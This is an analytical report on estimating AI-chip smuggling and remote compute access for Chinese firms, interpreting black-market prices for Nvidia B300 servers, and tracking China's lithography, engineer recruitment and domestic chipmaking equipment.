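Documents alone support only a tiny part of any of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the prices in Epoch's database, 660,000 H100e would be worth about $12 billion, roughly 900 times as much. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so its figure is a minimum and is little help in estimating the total.

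### Trade records that don't match

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice in trade data, as an export from one and an import to the other. Economists compare the two records, a method called mirror statistics. This can reveal smuggling if someone hides a shipment from the exporting country's customs office but declares it correctly on arrival.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch, September 2026). If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100 equivalents at the Supermicro price of roughly $18,000 each. The number would be half as large if importers declared the much higher prices that smuggled chips fetch in China.

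Writing for SemiAnalysis, Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspected AI chips in public trade statistics for 2026. The same conversion gives about 300,000 to 600,000 H100e, which would be close to Epoch's total for the previous two years. Using private data as well, they say more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is 1.0 to 1.7 million H100e, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per H100 and 2 per B200, including cooling. This is in the upper part of Epoch's interval or just above it, but it probably includes chips that arrived in 2026.

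Their most striking statistic is that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Legal trade can explain much of this gap, because China's customs office records where goods were made, while Taiwan's records where exporters sent them. If a Taiwanese factory sells $100 million of ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to a bank in Shanghai, Taiwan records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Taiwan. These legal sales create a $100 million gap. The ratio of 75 is also large partly because Taiwan's direct exports to China are small, so the gap in dollars is more informative.

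Ordinary servers contribute because they share a customs code with AI servers, and the United States doesn't restrict them. Nanos and colleagues separate the two by price. The servers they trace through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and they argue that only AI servers cost that much. The argument is good, because if an AI server costs $450,000 and an ordinary one $20,000, an average of $400,000 means that AI servers make up 88 per cent of the units and over 99 per cent of the value. But we can't tell from an average price whether an AI server was legal. Licensed H200s also come from Taiwanese factories and pass through the United States, so they too could widen the gap with Taiwan in 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, which would explain about $1 billion of the gap.

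The public statistics can miss smuggled chips, though Nanos and colleagues call them "infallible". Shipments that smugglers misdeclare at both borders leave no gap between the two countries' figures, and Beijing could reclassify the imports or stop publishing the data. A rise in one country's imports is even weaker evidence. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) describes fears that Malaysia had become a stopover for chips on their way to China. But Malaysia was also building data centres, some of them for Chinese tenants, and its import figures alone don't show how many of the chips stayed.

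### Nvidia's reply

In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, said it had found 32 Nvidia B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom, but couldn't tell where the chips physically were. In response, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling.

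Nvidia has a point when smuggled chips are measured against the whole market, since Epoch's central estimate puts them at about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. But they make up a third of China's own computing power, which is the relevant comparison for judging leverage. Nvidia knows more about its customers than outside analysts do, but it has published little that would let others check its claim. It has also already been paid for chips that are later smuggled, and it would bear some of the cost of stricter tracking.

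### Why prosecutions are a poor guide

The number of smuggling cases depends on how hard governments look as well as on how much smugglers move. Suppose smuggling halves from 400,000 H100e a year to 200,000, while the detection rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. Investigators then find 60,000 H100e instead of 40,000, and the news wrongly reports that smuggling has surged.

Governments have been looking harder. The White House asked Congress to raise the budget of BIS by 64 per cent for 2026, to $313 million. Malaysia, under pressure from Washington, began to require permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Its customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million in June 2026, as The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)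 reports, and the $12.2 million shipment in October. Both seizures came after the permit rule gave customs a new legal ground to make them, so they can't show that traffic through Malaysia grew. Together they were worth about $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the trade gap that Juniewicz found for the previous two years.

Charges also come long after the smuggling. US prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March 2026, but the shipments they are most confident reached China date from April and May 2025. Counting that case by charge date would place the smuggling almost a year too late, and a count by shipment date is too low for the most recent year because its cases haven't surfaced yet. A fall in prosecutions is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the controls work or that investigators have given up.

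A random audit would avoid the need to guess a detection rate. If inspectors chose 1,000 exported chips at random and couldn't locate 40 of them, they could estimate that about 4 per cent of all exported chips were missing, plus or minus 1.2 percentage points. In practice the margin would be wider, because chips travel in large batches and a single buyer could account for most of the missing ones. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed can't be used this way, because the US government requested it for a customer it already suspected. Software that lets a chip's owner prove where it is would make random checks cheap, and CNAS wants BIS to require such proof from buyers abroad. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview about a study of these methods, Tavenner (2026) notes that policymakers increasingly favour them because chips still reach smugglers despite tighter enforcement.

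### Computing power rented abroad

*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes remote access before the November 2026 rule as "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import restricted chips. BIS did not estimate the scale of this access when it announced the rule.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 1.03 million H100e in data centres abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than it finds for smuggled, licensed or Chinese-made chips. The estimate adds up the foreign data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, of which the largest unknown is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle provides for ByteDance. It includes guesses for facilities in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for data centres that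 nobody has identified. The figure is very uncertain, and none of the four largest American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power served Chinese customers.

China's limits on sending its users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle to using these chips for large training runs than the delay in sending data over long distances. ChinaTalk cites the delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can do such runs, but it seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. During training, chips exchange most of their data with others in the same building, so the user's distance matters little.

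Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is a third of the computing power inside China, but less than a quarter if the total includes ChinaTalk's figure for remote access. Grunewald puts smuggled and rented chips together at almost half of China's computing power. Adding the two categories risks counting Megaspeed's missing chips twice, because Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so the same chips could be included as both smuggled and rented.

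The remote-access rule shows early signs of having an effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quotes banking executives who said banks had already put about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres on hold. That article appeared two days before BIS announced the rule, so the banks were reacting to a smuggling investigation and the prospect of new controls. The stalled loans affect computing power that Chinese companies might have rented in a year or two, not what they are using now.

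The total is too uncertain to show whether the rule works. If remote access halved, ChinaTalk's method would probably give about 500,000 H100e, with a range of roughly 300,000 to 900,000 that overlaps the old range. An analyst could learn more by following a fixed list, such as the 20 largest overseas data centres with Chinese tenants, and checking each one after 17 February 2027, when existing operators must have a licence. The analyst would record whether BIS granted the licence, whether the Chinese customer left, and who now uses the chips.

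BIS will hold some of the most useful data, because it will see the licence applications and, as Morrison Foerster explains, exporters must report shipments to American-owned data centres in the five newly restricted countries. Even yearly totals of licences granted and refused would help outsiders if BIS published them. Customs records could show whether new servers are still reaching the region. Epoch AI already uses them in a database of AI chip imports, updated in November 2026 according to its *Geopolitics of AI* page.

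Analysts should also track chips that data centre operators resell. If a data centre in Johor loses its Chinese tenant and its servers then turn up in Shenzhen, remote access has fallen, but smuggling has risen by the same amount and is harder to reverse.

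## Reading black-market prices

Estimates of smuggled quantities come out months late and have wide ranges, but traders in Shenzhen quote new prices for restricted chips almost every week. Analysts usually convert these prices into a premium, which is the price of a chip inside China divided by its price where sale is legal. A premium of 1 means the controls add nothing to what Chinese buyers pay.

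### The price of a B300 server in 2026

A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has the best run of price quotes. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, put its US price at about $550,000 in April, up from $500,000 in late 2025. Over the same months, the Chinese price rose from about 4 million yuan to about 7 million. Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*, which summarises the *Financial Times*, gives a June figure. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing about people who resell these servers, has quotes for April, September and October. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) give quotes for November.

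The table uses 6.83 yuan to the dollar until June and 6.7 after that, the rates implied by the reports.

| 2026, unless stated | Chinese quote, million yuan | In dollars | US price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 | $0.59 million | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April | 5.5–7 | $0.8–1.0 million | $550,000 | 1.5–1.9 |
| June | Over 8 | $1.2 million | $550,000 | 2.1 |
| September | Over 15 | $2.2 million | $550,000 | 4.1 |
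| 10 October | Over 17 | $2.5 million | $550,000 | 4.6 |
| 9 November | 19 | $2.8 million | $550,000 | 5.1 |
| 26 November | 18–23 | $2.75–3.4 million | $550,000 | 5–6.2 |

The midpoint of the last range is about 20 million yuan, or a premium of about 5.5. Leiphone's *B300半年涨三倍*, from 3 August, reports that the price tripled in half a year, which fits between the June and September rows.

The premium depends heavily on the US price. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* compares the June quote with a US price of around $400,000, which makes the premium nearly 3 instead of 2.1. The US price of $550,000 may be too low for November, because legal buyers also face a shortage, which Washington didn't cause. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) cites a Taiwanese report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive,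 so a legal buyer in a hurry might have to pay more. It also cites a rental index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup, on which the hourly price of a B300 rose 58 per cent in a year, from $4.55 to $7.19. If the price of a server for immediate delivery had risen by the same percentage from $500,000, it would be $790,000, and the late-November premium would be 3.8.

Earlier premiums were lower, though the evidence for them is thin. Epoch AI lists both the maker's price and the resale price for two deals from 2024. One broker sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, 2.1 times the maker's price of $50 million. Another sold 4,800 chips for $230 million, 1.3 times the maker's price of $180 million. Both charged about $50,000 a chip, and the premiums differ because the estimated maker's price is $25,000 a chip in the first deal and $37,500 in the second.

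### What the premium pays for

The first part of the premium is the cost of getting a server into China. Import tax is 13 per cent, and brokers' fees can be small. One reseller in Caijing's article hoped to earn $5,000 a server. In late 2025, a $500,000 server would have cost $565,000 with tax, and the Chinese quote was about $590,000. Either many sellers weren't paying the tax or they charged almost nothing for the risk of getting caught. Either way, the controls had very little effect on the price of these servers then.

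Risk is the second part. If a smuggler loses a share q of shipments and recovers nothing, the price of the rest has to rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − q) to cover the loss. Losing one shipment in five adds 25 per cent, and losing half doubles the price. Smugglers also want to be paid for the risk of prison, which the formula leaves out. Fortune (2026) describes a US case in which prosecutors say smugglers got 400 A100 chips to China, while law enforcement disrupted attempts to send ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

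If transport and brokers add 5 per cent, one shipment in five is lost, and the importer pays the tax, a $550,000 server costs about $820,000 delivered to Shenzhen. The quote on 10 October was $2.5 million, about $1.7 million more. Seizures could explain the whole quote only if smugglers were losing three shipments in four, and the seizures that governments have announced are far below that rate. The remainder is mostly a premium that buyers pay because servers are scarce.

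Fraud and broken contracts also affect what buyers will pay. On 8 September, a Shenzhen contract that Caijing saw offered a B300 server for 10.3 million yuan with delivery in four to eight weeks, while a server available immediately cost over 15 million. If buyers lost all their money when a deal failed, these prices would imply a 69 per cent chance of delivery (10.3 ÷ 15). This is only a rough guide to trust in sellers, because buyers may get refunds and part of the price gap reflects the wait.

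Sellers have reason to break contracts for future delivery when prices rise. A reseller told Caijing that a seller who has promised a server for 7 million yuan, and finds on delivery day that it would fetch 13 million, can pay a 30 per cent penalty, sell to someone else and still come out almost 4 million ahead. He claimed that all the servers available for immediate sale came from broken contracts like this, which is surely an exaggeration. But an analyst who mixes immediate and future prices in one series will see price jumps that never happened.

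Prices of older chips are a cleaner measure of scarcity, because many of these chips were in China before the controls and can be resold without the risk of crossing a border. In June, servers with A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, were selling for up to 600,000 yuan, about three times their price in late 2025 (James 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, citing the *Financial Times*). The price of a B300 server only doubled over roughly the same period. Buyers who couldn't get new chips were bidding up old ones. But James attributes the rise partly to a Chinese customs freeze, which raises the premium just as an American crackdown does.

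### Why a price needs a quantity

A rising black-market premium can mean that the controls are working or that China wants many more chips. Fewer chips arrive in the first case and more in the second, so an analyst needs both the premium and the number of chips that arrive.

| | Fewer restricted chips reach China | More restricted chips reach China |
|---|---|---|
| **Premium rises** | Enforcement is biting | Demand is growing |
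| **Premium falls** | Buyers are moving to substitutes | Leakage is widening |

When enforcement improves, smugglers deliver less and buyers bid up the price. When demand grows, the price also rises, but it draws in more smugglers and deliveries increase. When smugglers find an easier route, they deliver more and undercut one another, so the price falls. When buyers find a good alternative, the price also falls, but smugglers quit because the profit no longer justifies the risk. The last case is the most worrying for the United States, because better enforcement can't bring the buyers back.

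Price and quantity can also fall together for other reasons, such as Chinese companies cutting their AI budgets or renting more chips abroad. If buyers are switching to Huawei, its chip prices and orders should hold up while Nvidia's premium falls. If companies are cutting their budgets, Huawei's prices and orders would fall too. If they are renting abroad, rents there would rise.

Evidence from the first half of 2026 is hard to place in the table. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) traces the price jump directly to the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder on 19 March, which it says sharply reduced supply. Traders gave the *Financial Times* a similar account, dating the squeeze to investigations that began late in 2025. These accounts would put China in the top-left cell. But in June, Leiphone's *存储巨头上市估值冲万亿* described large Chinese companies buying thousands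 of B300 servers without hiding their identities. Based on rated speed on four-bit numbers, a B300 chip is worth about 3.5 H100e, so 4,000 servers would come to more than 110,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of Epoch's estimate of what was smuggled in during all of 2025.

Demand grew. Pan and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of global token use, a measure of how much text AI models process, rose from 5 to 32 per cent in the year to March. Semafor reported that big Chinese companies were scrambling for Huawei chips while B300 prices doubled, so they were not leaving Nvidia for something better. For the half-year as a whole, the top-right cell seems more likely than the top-left, with enforcement raising the price of each server. However, traders have an interest in telling reporters that supply is short, since it justifies their prices.

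A high premium also attracts new smugglers. At April's prices, a smuggler could make at most about $475,000 on a server, before any costs beyond the US price. By late November, the maximum was about $2.85 million. Because profits like that draw more people into smuggling, a premium that stays above 5 for a year would be stronger evidence of effective enforcement than one that lasts a month. Rare-earth prices jumped after China restricted exports in 2010 and later collapsed, so a spike doesn't show that leverage will last.

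### The market after the November rule

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. Within a week, sellers were offering unusually large numbers of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, summarising a CNBC report). The chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the surge came directly from the rule.

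Outside China, prices fell, as one would expect when supply rises. The Liquid Compute index went from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, and the company's chief executive said Asian data centres were looking for customers in the United States. Inside China, asking prices for servers kept rising. TMTPost's *华强北B300整机喊到2400万元前夜，DeepSeek摊开了国产推理算力的经济账*, published on 2 December, cites 24 million yuan in its headline, which would be a premium of 6.5.

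A glut of chips on one side of a border and a shortage on the other suggest that the controls are still keeping chips from crossing. Chinese companies that lose their rented chips also have a new reason to buy smuggled ones, which pushes up the price inside China. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, so many companies could be affected.

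Even so, the rule explains less of the price rise than the dates suggest. A week before BIS announced the rule, the price was already $2.8 million. By then Nvidia had introduced its own limits, which, Downing reports, require cloud companies to have at least 51 per cent non-Chinese customers. Those limits would push up prices in China even without the rule. The rule's own effects came later, when it led Nvidia to temporarily suspend server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

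No one has published a figure for the number of chips entering China since 19 November, so the four-way table can't yet be filled in. The displaced B300s could go to American customers or to Shenzhen. Even if all went to Shenzhen, "thousands" may not be many, since 4,000 chips would be equal to about 14,000 H100e, or 2 per cent of Epoch's estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Much larger numbers may follow as the 17 February deadline for existing data centres approaches. Sellers in Shenzhen have been promising delivery in four to twelve weeks, so chips diverted in late November would mostly arrive between the end of December and mid-February. A falling premium in those weeks, together with more servers in Chinese customs records, would mean that the rule had caused chips that were previously rented out to be smuggled instead.

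Yicai's senior industry source expects Chinese companies to build with domestic servers next year, even if that means moving more slowly and earning less. If that lowers the B300 premium, the bottom-left cell would apply, but the source describes companies being forced to accept a worse alternative, so the United States would keep some leverage as long as domestic servers remained worse.

### What the quotes leave out

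Almost every figure in the series is an asking price. Caijing followed a reseller, Zhou Zijie, who spent nearly two months looking for B300 servers in Shenzhen without completing a deal. One evening he went to a hotel where a server owner was supposed to be staying and found 40 or 50 brokers waiting. If each of them advertised the same server, an analyst would count at least 40 offers. The buyers weren't reliable either, and one sent a forged record of bank transfers to prove he had money.

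Zhou found a seller who had a server but would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. The quoted price of such a server is part of a package deal. Other sellers had sold restaurant food, gold or bitcoin before servers, and knew little about what they were selling.

The offers that followed the November rule have similar problems. CNBC relied on three people, two of them unnamed, and none of the reports confirms that a sale took place. GPU Mart and Liquid Compute, which is building an exchange for computing power, both gain from publicity about a flood of chips. One vendor in Shenzhen said that Russians and Iranians also buy from him, so not all the chips on sale there end up in Chinese data centres.

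Memory shortages raise server prices everywhere. Each B300 contains 288 gigabytes of HBM, and the server needs ordinary memory too, so an analyst who watches only the Chinese price will mistake more expensive memory for stronger controls. Dividing the Chinese price by the US price removes this effect if both prices are from the same week and for servers with the same amount of memory. The table above divides seven months of Chinese quotes by a single US quote, so its ratios may still reflect changes in memory prices.

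### Rents and other better series

Rental rates would be harder to fake, because a broker who owns no chips can't supply an hour of computing. An analyst could also test an offer by paying for a day. Many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware in case the United States sanctions them, as Pan and colleagues report, so renting is a normal way to get access to it.

The available rents show a lower premium than the sale prices do. In April, a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. Liquid Compute's index was probably near $6 at the time, judging by its steady rise from $4.55 to $7.72. That makes the rental premium about 0.8, while the premium on buying a server was as high as 1.9. Part of this gap arises because a year's contract is usually cheaper per hour than a short one. But in 2024, GZERO Media's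 *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* also reported lower rents in China, at about $6 an hour for an eight-A100 server compared with $10 in the United States.

One explanation is that rents reflect the current scarcity of computing power, while sale prices also reflect expectations of future scarcity. At April's prices, a Chinese owner would have needed 37 months of rent to recover the cost of a B300 server, before paying for electricity, compared with about 16 months for an American owner. Buyers either expected rents to rise a lot or, if they planned to use the servers themselves, were paying for guaranteed access. Alternatively, the sale quotes may have been inflated.

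Analysts should track rental prices separately for each chip. Huxiu's *囤卡三年* (2026) cites estimates that Chinese AI data centres use an average of only about 30 per cent of their capacity, and reports that H100 rents have fallen from over $7 an hour in early 2024 to about $3.40. It also reports that the newest chips remain scarce, which an average across all chips would hide by suggesting a glut. The tripling in the price of A100 servers is hard to explain if older chips are sitting idle. Location may partly explain it, since many of the idle centres are in western China, far from most customers.

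A useful monthly record would include the rent of a B300 inside and outside China on contracts of the same length, the price of a server for immediate and for later delivery, and the price of Huawei's best chip. In September, a B300 server at 15 million yuan cost about $80,000 per H100e, close to the $75,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, although the B300 price covers a whole server. By late November, the B300 figure was around $107,000. If Chinese buyers paid less per H100e for smuggled Nvidia chips than for Huawei ones while both were in good supply, that would show a preference for Huawei that no ban or customs freeze could explain.

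## Tracking engineers, chipmaking machines and stockpiles

Black-market prices react to a new rule within days. Changes in the engineers and machines behind China's own chips come years before changes in output, so they should give the longest warning that American leverage is eroding irreversibly. Lithography has the best record of how long this lag can be.

### From the first machine to volume production

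ASML is almost the only precedent for developing advanced lithography machines, with nearly 99 per cent of the immersion DUV market and all of the EUV market. The dates below come from the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

| Stage | Immersion DUV | Years before volume production | EUV | Years before volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machines | 2004 | 14 | 2006 | 14 |
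| Mature design (DUV) or full prototype (EUV) | 2009 | 9 | 2010 | 10 |
| Machine good enough for the target chips | 2015 | 3 | 2017 | 3 |
| Target chips in volume | 2018 (7 nm) | – | 2020 (5 nm) | – |

The Institute for Progress dates the first immersion sale to 2003, which makes little difference.

Most of those 14 years went into making the machines reliable. A factory machine has to line up each layer with the one below to within a few nanometres, expose more than a hundred wafers an hour, and keep doing so for months. Engineers find many faults only by running real wafers, so a chipmaker has to give factory time to a machine that loses money at first. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML to keep its EUV work going.

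The AI Futures Project uses ASML's history to forecast China's progress in lithography. It judges that the immersion prototype SMIC was testing in 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed another 8 to 11 years to reach 7-nanometre production, so at the same pace China would reach it between 2033 and 2036. The same method gives 2037 to 2039 for EUV. Counting instead from the start of each country's lithography programme gives 2032 to 2038 for immersion and 2038 to 2044 for EUV.

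These dates rest on one company's history. Toolmakers that follow ASML can skip its dead ends, such as its early attempt to make EUV light from xenon instead of tin, and they can steal designs or use AI to simulate experiments. But Chinese toolmakers have less experienced suppliers and customers than ASML had, and they still need time running their machines on real wafers. The forecast seems a reasonable starting point, though I expect the advantages to outweigh the handicaps if Beijing makes its chipmakers use Chinese machines.

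### Engineers

In October 2022, the United States began requiring its citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even if no American product was involved. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, and US toolmakers pulled people out of Chinese factories. A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries. The rule now mainly affects Americans working for Chinese firms, who can avoid it by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was a US citizen for years, but the company's 2024 annual report lists him as Chinese.

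The rule doesn't reach Dutch, Korean or Taiwanese engineers, and Chinese firms have recruited from all three groups. Former ASML engineers worked on China's EUV prototype, according to a Reuters investigation that TrendForce (2025) summarises. Reuters' sources thought building the machine would have been nearly impossible without them.

South Korea has responded with prosecutions. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT. In May prosecutors charged a former employee of SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary with photographing thousands of pages of technical documents before moving to Huawei's chip unit. In December they indicted ten more people over Samsung technology that allegedly went to CXMT, and said one researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand.

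That last case shows how late a prosecution can come. Prosecutors date the first leak to about 2016, soon after CXMT's founding, and say the company began mass production of that class of memory in 2023. The charges came two years after that, about nine years after the recruitment.

Taiwanese investigators said in March 2025 that they were looking into 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. They accused one of them, SMIC, of hiring through a firm registered in Samoa. TSMC's best-known recent case, the alleged theft of its 2-nanometre secrets, involves the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, so it doesn't belong in a count of Taiwanese trade-secret cases used to measure Chinese progress.

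A count of departing engineers would be more timely than a count of prosecutions, but departures are hard to count and harder to interpret. Dutch privacy law limits ASML's ability to track former staff, and Reuters reported that some recruits to the EUV project worked under false names. Even a complete count would weight all engineers equally, although much of what a chipmaker needs to know exists only in the habits of people who have worked together.

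Liang Mong Song is the usual example of what a senior engineer's move can achieve. He left TSMC for Samsung, then joined SMIC in 2017 and brought engineers with him. SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips two years later and 7-nanometre chips within five. But hiring a senior engineer isn't enough on its own. Wuhan Hongxin, a start-up foundry, hired TSMC's former research chief, Chiang Shang-yi, in 2019 and collapsed without making a chip.

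The engineers who move may also lack the skills the target country still needs. One of the biggest obstacles for the EUV prototype is its mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss can make precisely enough, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. Zeiss keeps this work in a subsidiary that serves only ASML. Ten people from the right workshop at Zeiss might help more with the mirrors than a hundred specialists in light sources.

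AI researchers matter at a later stage, because good ones can get more out of scarce chips. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, tracked researchers whose papers were among the strongest at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent, and the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent.

A Carnegie Endowment study from December 2025 followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there. A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek's authors in 2025 found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. A count of researchers leaving the United States would miss that group.

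Beijing also restricts its own specialists. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Beijing may think these people know something worth protecting, or it may fear they won't come back. The restrictions also make the data less reliable, because researchers who stop travelling and publishing drop out of conference statistics while they carry on working.

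### Chinese lithography in December 2026

China now builds its own immersion lithography machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a July Reuters report in The Straits Times, identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders set up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). The company took in teams from Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up that built the 2025 prototype, and from SMEE, the older state-backed lithography company. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for customers that include SMIC and CXMT.

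Accounts of the machines' progress differ. Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that chipmakers already had the first five and were testing them for 28-nanometre production, a process several generations behind SMIC's best.

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares Aishengna's planned five machines a year with ASML's 130, which makes the plan look less important than it could be. If a machine exposes 140 wafers an hour, runs 70 per cent of the time and needs 30 exposures for each 7-nanometre wafer, it could handle about 2,350 wafers a month. Twenty-five machines could handle about 59,000, roughly SMIC's whole advanced capacity for 2026. These assumptions are generous for a new machine, but they mean that analysts should pay more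 attention to what Aishengna's machines can print than to how many it makes.

Chinese machines limited to 28 nanometres could still help SMIC make AI chips. SMIC could use them for ordinary chips and for the less demanding layers of advanced ones, and reserve its ASML machines for the hardest layers. This could raise 7-nanometre output years before any Chinese machine can print at 7 nanometres on its own.

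The investment bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). That is much earlier than the AI Futures Project's forecast for the 2030s, but UBS is forecasting when China will make the machines in volume, not when it will use them to make 7-nanometre chips in volume. If Aishengna's 2026 machines match ASML's mature design of 2009 and China then follows ASML's timeline, Chinese 7-nanometre production on them would come between 2032 and 2035. The July news therefore brings the 7-nanometre forecast forward by only about a year.

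SMEE's record is a good reason to discount announcements. It built a 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has sold almost none. In December 2023 one of its shareholders announced a 28-nanometre machine online and quickly deleted the post. Two years later a government contract for a machine with "800" in its model number revived the rumour, but the machine on order was probably an older type. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's latest claim that its new machines are moving into volume production with more than 90 per cent of key components made in China. This may be true, but only orders from chipmakers would confirm it.

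The EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. The prototype, finished in early 2025, fills most of a factory floor and can generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it that December. Engineers built it partly from components salvaged from older ASML machines. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. UBS doubts that China will have an EUV tool within a decade.

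Even a working chip in 2028 would be far from volume production. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030, but the AI Futures Project points out that ASML's own tools were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first volume-production machines needed about 250 watts. According to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, the Korean materials scientist Ahn Jin-ho suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*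 adds that Chinese research funding rewards projects for political backing even when they aren't technically viable.

### The domestic share of factory equipment

Chinese toolmakers have done better at other steps in chipmaking than at lithography. Figures for their share of the equipment in Chinese factories differ widely. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts it at 8 per cent in 2021 and 23.2 per cent in 2025, and forecasts 39 per cent in 2030. *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) gives the Chinese industry association's figure of 35 per cent for 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier.

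The Korean trade-press article *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) reports that Chinese tools make up about 23 per cent of annual spending but 35 per cent of the tools installed. If the two figures cover the same purchases, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as a foreign one. The share of spending is a more useful measure of leverage because the most expensive tools are often the hardest to replace.

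| Equipment or material | Position of Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | Over 40% of the Chinese market in 2025 |
| Polishing | Gained eight points of market share, 2019–2024 |
| Ion implantation | Gained market share in 2025 |
| Measurement and inspection | Steady but slower progress |
| Lithography | Among the weakest segments |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for immersion | Under 1% |
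| Assembly, testing and packaging tools | Lost market share in 2025 |

The rows come from van Gerven, Yole, CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University) and CSET's update by Tavenner (2026), *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*. The figure for chemicals is from James (2026), *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

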